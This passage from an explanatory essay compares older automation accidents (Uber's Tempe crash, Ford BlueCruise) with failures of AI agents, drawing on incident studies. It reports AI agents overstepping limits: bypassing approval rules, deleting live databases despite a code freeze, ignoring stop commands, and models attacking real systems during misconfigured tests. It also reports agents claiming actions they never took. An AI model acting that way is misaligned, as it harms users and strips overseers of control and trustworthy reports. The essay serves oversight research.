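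Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

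The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing causes.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it kept Volvo's system on. Uber had solved the two technical problems that led it to disable that system. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system's braking command should prevail. It had also removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times as fast, and put a second person back in the car.

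### The case in court

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county. In March 2019 that county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and sent the case back. Fortune (2019) reported that the police were to investigate Vasquez further. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

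In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone, and that a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

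Vasquez needed to respond instantly only because she had been looking away. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on a law journal's website, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond that fast, but it would be fairer to ask whether an employer can expect one person to stay alert while watching a car drive itself night after night. Bainbridge had questioned in 1983 whether industrial operators could sustain that kind of attention, and the NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

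### Ford's hands-free system

Vasquez had at least three weeks of training. Ford's customers get far less preparation to use BlueCruise, which lets them take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road.

In March 2026 the NTSB announced its findings on two fatal crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise (Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). In San Antonio in February 2024, one of the cars hit a vehicle stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing that vehicle's driver. A navigation system had probably distracted the Ford's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, a speeding Ford hit two stationary vehicles and killed both their drivers. The Ford's driver was drunk and using a phone. Neither the driver nor the automation braked or steered away in either crash.

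The NTSB found that the drivers had relied too much on the automation and that the cars' driver monitoring, which is meant to detect distraction, had missed glances away from the road. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The arrangement can be unsafe even without such defects, because if a system may fail to brake for a stopped car, its safety depends on the driver's attention, and therefore on how well the car monitors it.

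Federal rules do not require these systems to record data during a crash, so manufacturers often cannot report such crashes properly. The missing data also make it hard to tell how often drivers fail to step in, or how often they step in successfully.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. Elish, who had earlier studied lawsuits over autopilots, uses the term for cases in which people blame a human who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Companies may create a moral crumple zone deliberately or by accident.

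Elish argues that news coverage helps create "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for the failures of automated systems they had limited control over. Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it "primarily on human error". An Associated Press story on the regulator's report opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end.

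The Tempe case partly fits this pattern. Uber disabled Volvo's automatic braking, limited its own software's braking and removed the second operator. Vasquez made none of those decisions but was the only one to face criminal charges. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people, and prosecutors also charged the driver.

However, Elish's idea applies only if the person had limited control, and Vasquez could have prevented the crash by watching the road. Some operators neglect a duty they could perform, and calling them all crumple zones would excuse that. The drunk driver in Philadelphia is an even clearer example of such neglect. Uber also faced some consequences, as it settled with the family and closed its Arizona operation.

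Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but the criminal case left out much of what the NTSB had found. Uber had caught 18 operators using phones despite checking only rarely, so it had good reason to expect others to do the same. A criminal court decides whether a defendant committed a particular crime, while accident investigators can assign responsibility more widely. The investigators' findings are more useful for preventing crashes, because punishing one operator does little to keep others alert.

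The same problem arises with other uses of AI. European law requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. They argue that overseers need to recognise when to act and have enough control to do so.

### How AI agents fail their users

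Researchers studying AI agents have begun to use older work on automation. Wang and colleagues cite research on mode error and automation surprise to explain how people lose track of what a system is doing. They searched two public databases of AI incidents and kept 695 in which something went wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could involve several.

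In the most common kind of incident, with 261 cases, an agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. In 81 incidents, users could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent. In another 60, users could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of those the agent was working largely on its own.

Wang and colleagues define agents broadly. About two thirds of the incidents involved systems with little autonomy, including chatbots and smart speakers. The databases also depend on news reports, so the counts do not show how common each failure is. The individual cases are more useful:

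- Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights while fixing a bug. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.
- A coding agent running in the program Cursor used a digital key that a company had issued for managing web domains. The key also carried the power to delete live data, and the agent deleted the company's database and backups in about nine seconds.
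- An agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails in bulk. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to get to her computer to end the program. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

In the first two cases, the people in charge were wrong about what the agent had permission to do. In the third, the user clearly had the right to stop the agent, but her command did not take effect.

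In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied users' complaints. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. Those posts described 6,623 separate failures.

| Failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% |
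| Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departs from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reports actions it did not take | 10.3% |
| Does work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Takes a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asks for permission it does not need | 1.2% |

The third and fourth rows resemble older problems. An agent that departs from the agreed plan can surprise its user much as an autopilot does when it changes mode. An agent that reports work it has not done is like the valve light at Three Mile Island, which indicated only that the valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed.

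Mittal and colleagues also showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users. Users thought the failures they rated most serious were also the hardest to notice. When first asked to recall an example, only about half gave a specific one. Surveys may therefore understate the problem, as they did with airline pilots in the 1990s.

For *Assistant or Actor*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rate each task from 1 to 5 on several measures. Students trusted the agent least (3.10) and most wanted it to ask first (4.65) when the task was writing and sending an email to a professor. Students objected when the agent acted without showing them what it was about to do, even if they thought the result was good. The researchers call this "delegation regret" and compare it to the surprise pilots felt when automation did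 something correct but unexpected.

The students were happy to let the agent search files or plan a schedule. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people want to approve irreversible actions that others will see. That is plausible, but only the email task clearly involved such an action, and the students may have disliked it for some other reason.

### Treating an AI system as a controller

Hazard analysis looks for dangers before an accident happens. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson helped to develop. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, each sending commands to a process and receiving information back. Finally, they ask which commands could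 be unsafe and what could cause them.

An AI system can appear in such a diagram as a controller, as the process people are controlling, or both. The method suits accidents in which no part broke. At Tempe, for example, the controller's picture of the road was wrong, limits on its braking kept it from stopping hard, and the person supervising it received no useful information.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only a simple arrangement. They do not analyze systems with several AI agents, with no single controller, or with control shared between a human and an AI, which they leave for later work. Shared control was central to many of the aviation and road accidents, so the most relevant part of the analysis remains to be done.

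### Models that attacked real systems

Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that it was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic examined the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

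These incidents resemble mode errors, except that the machine was also wrong about the setting. Attacking the systems would have been right in a simulation but was wrong on the real internet. The testers had made the same mistake, because they believed the models could not reach anything real. Permission to attack depended on that being true, and nobody had checked it properly.

But Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. The models fit the first two parts of Dekker and Woods's description of automation that is "wrong, strong and silent", because they acted powerfully on a mistaken picture of the world.

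Better instructions would have helped only if the models had followed them. A network with no physical connection to outside systems would have prevented the attacks regardless of the models' assumptions, much as a separate high-level trip keeps a tank from overfilling.

### Where the comparison with older automation weakens

The older accidents are a good guide to problems with what a system is permitted to do and whether it notifies its user. Like the backup manual mode on the John S. McCain, Kiro's inherited access removed a safeguard that required two people. A user whose agent sends an email without warning is in much the same position as a pilot whose autopilot changes mode unannounced.

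The comparison is weaker for modes. Researchers could list the rules for an airliner's mode changes and search them by computer for traps. Mittal and colleagues point out that older automated systems worked within a fixed set of actions, while agents interpret loose instructions in ordinary language and choose their own steps. Nobody can list all those steps in advance or label each one on a screen. An agent could still show which files and accounts it may use and what it is about to do, which would give users some of the information that a mode label gives pilots.

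Agents also have no certified operators. The FAA could require every 737 MAX pilot to train in a simulator, but no regulator can do that for everyone who asks an agent to tidy a folder. Wang and colleagues similarly note that the older research concerned trained operators of machines with fixed functions. Designers therefore have to rely less on training and more on limits that work even when the user is inexperienced or inattentive.

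One way to limit an AI agent is to have it ask for approval before each risky step. This is often easier for an agent than for an aircraft, because an agent can usually stop and wait. But users who approve dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them, so it makes more sense for the agent to ask only before steps that are hard to undo and to do the rest on its own.

An instruction typed to an AI agent has no fixed priority. In July 2025, the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had explicitly ordered a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent weighs such an order against its other instructions and can therefore break it. A priority module in a nuclear plant cannot do this because its ranking of commands is built into the device.

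Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its own AI models that puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

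The draft states clearly whose command should prevail when a person and a model disagree. Training a model to follow that rule is less reliable than building the rule into equipment, because the model may misread the situation or fail to apply the rule. For the most dangerous actions, developers would also need controls outside the model, such as an access key without permission to delete live data or a stop button that works from a phone.
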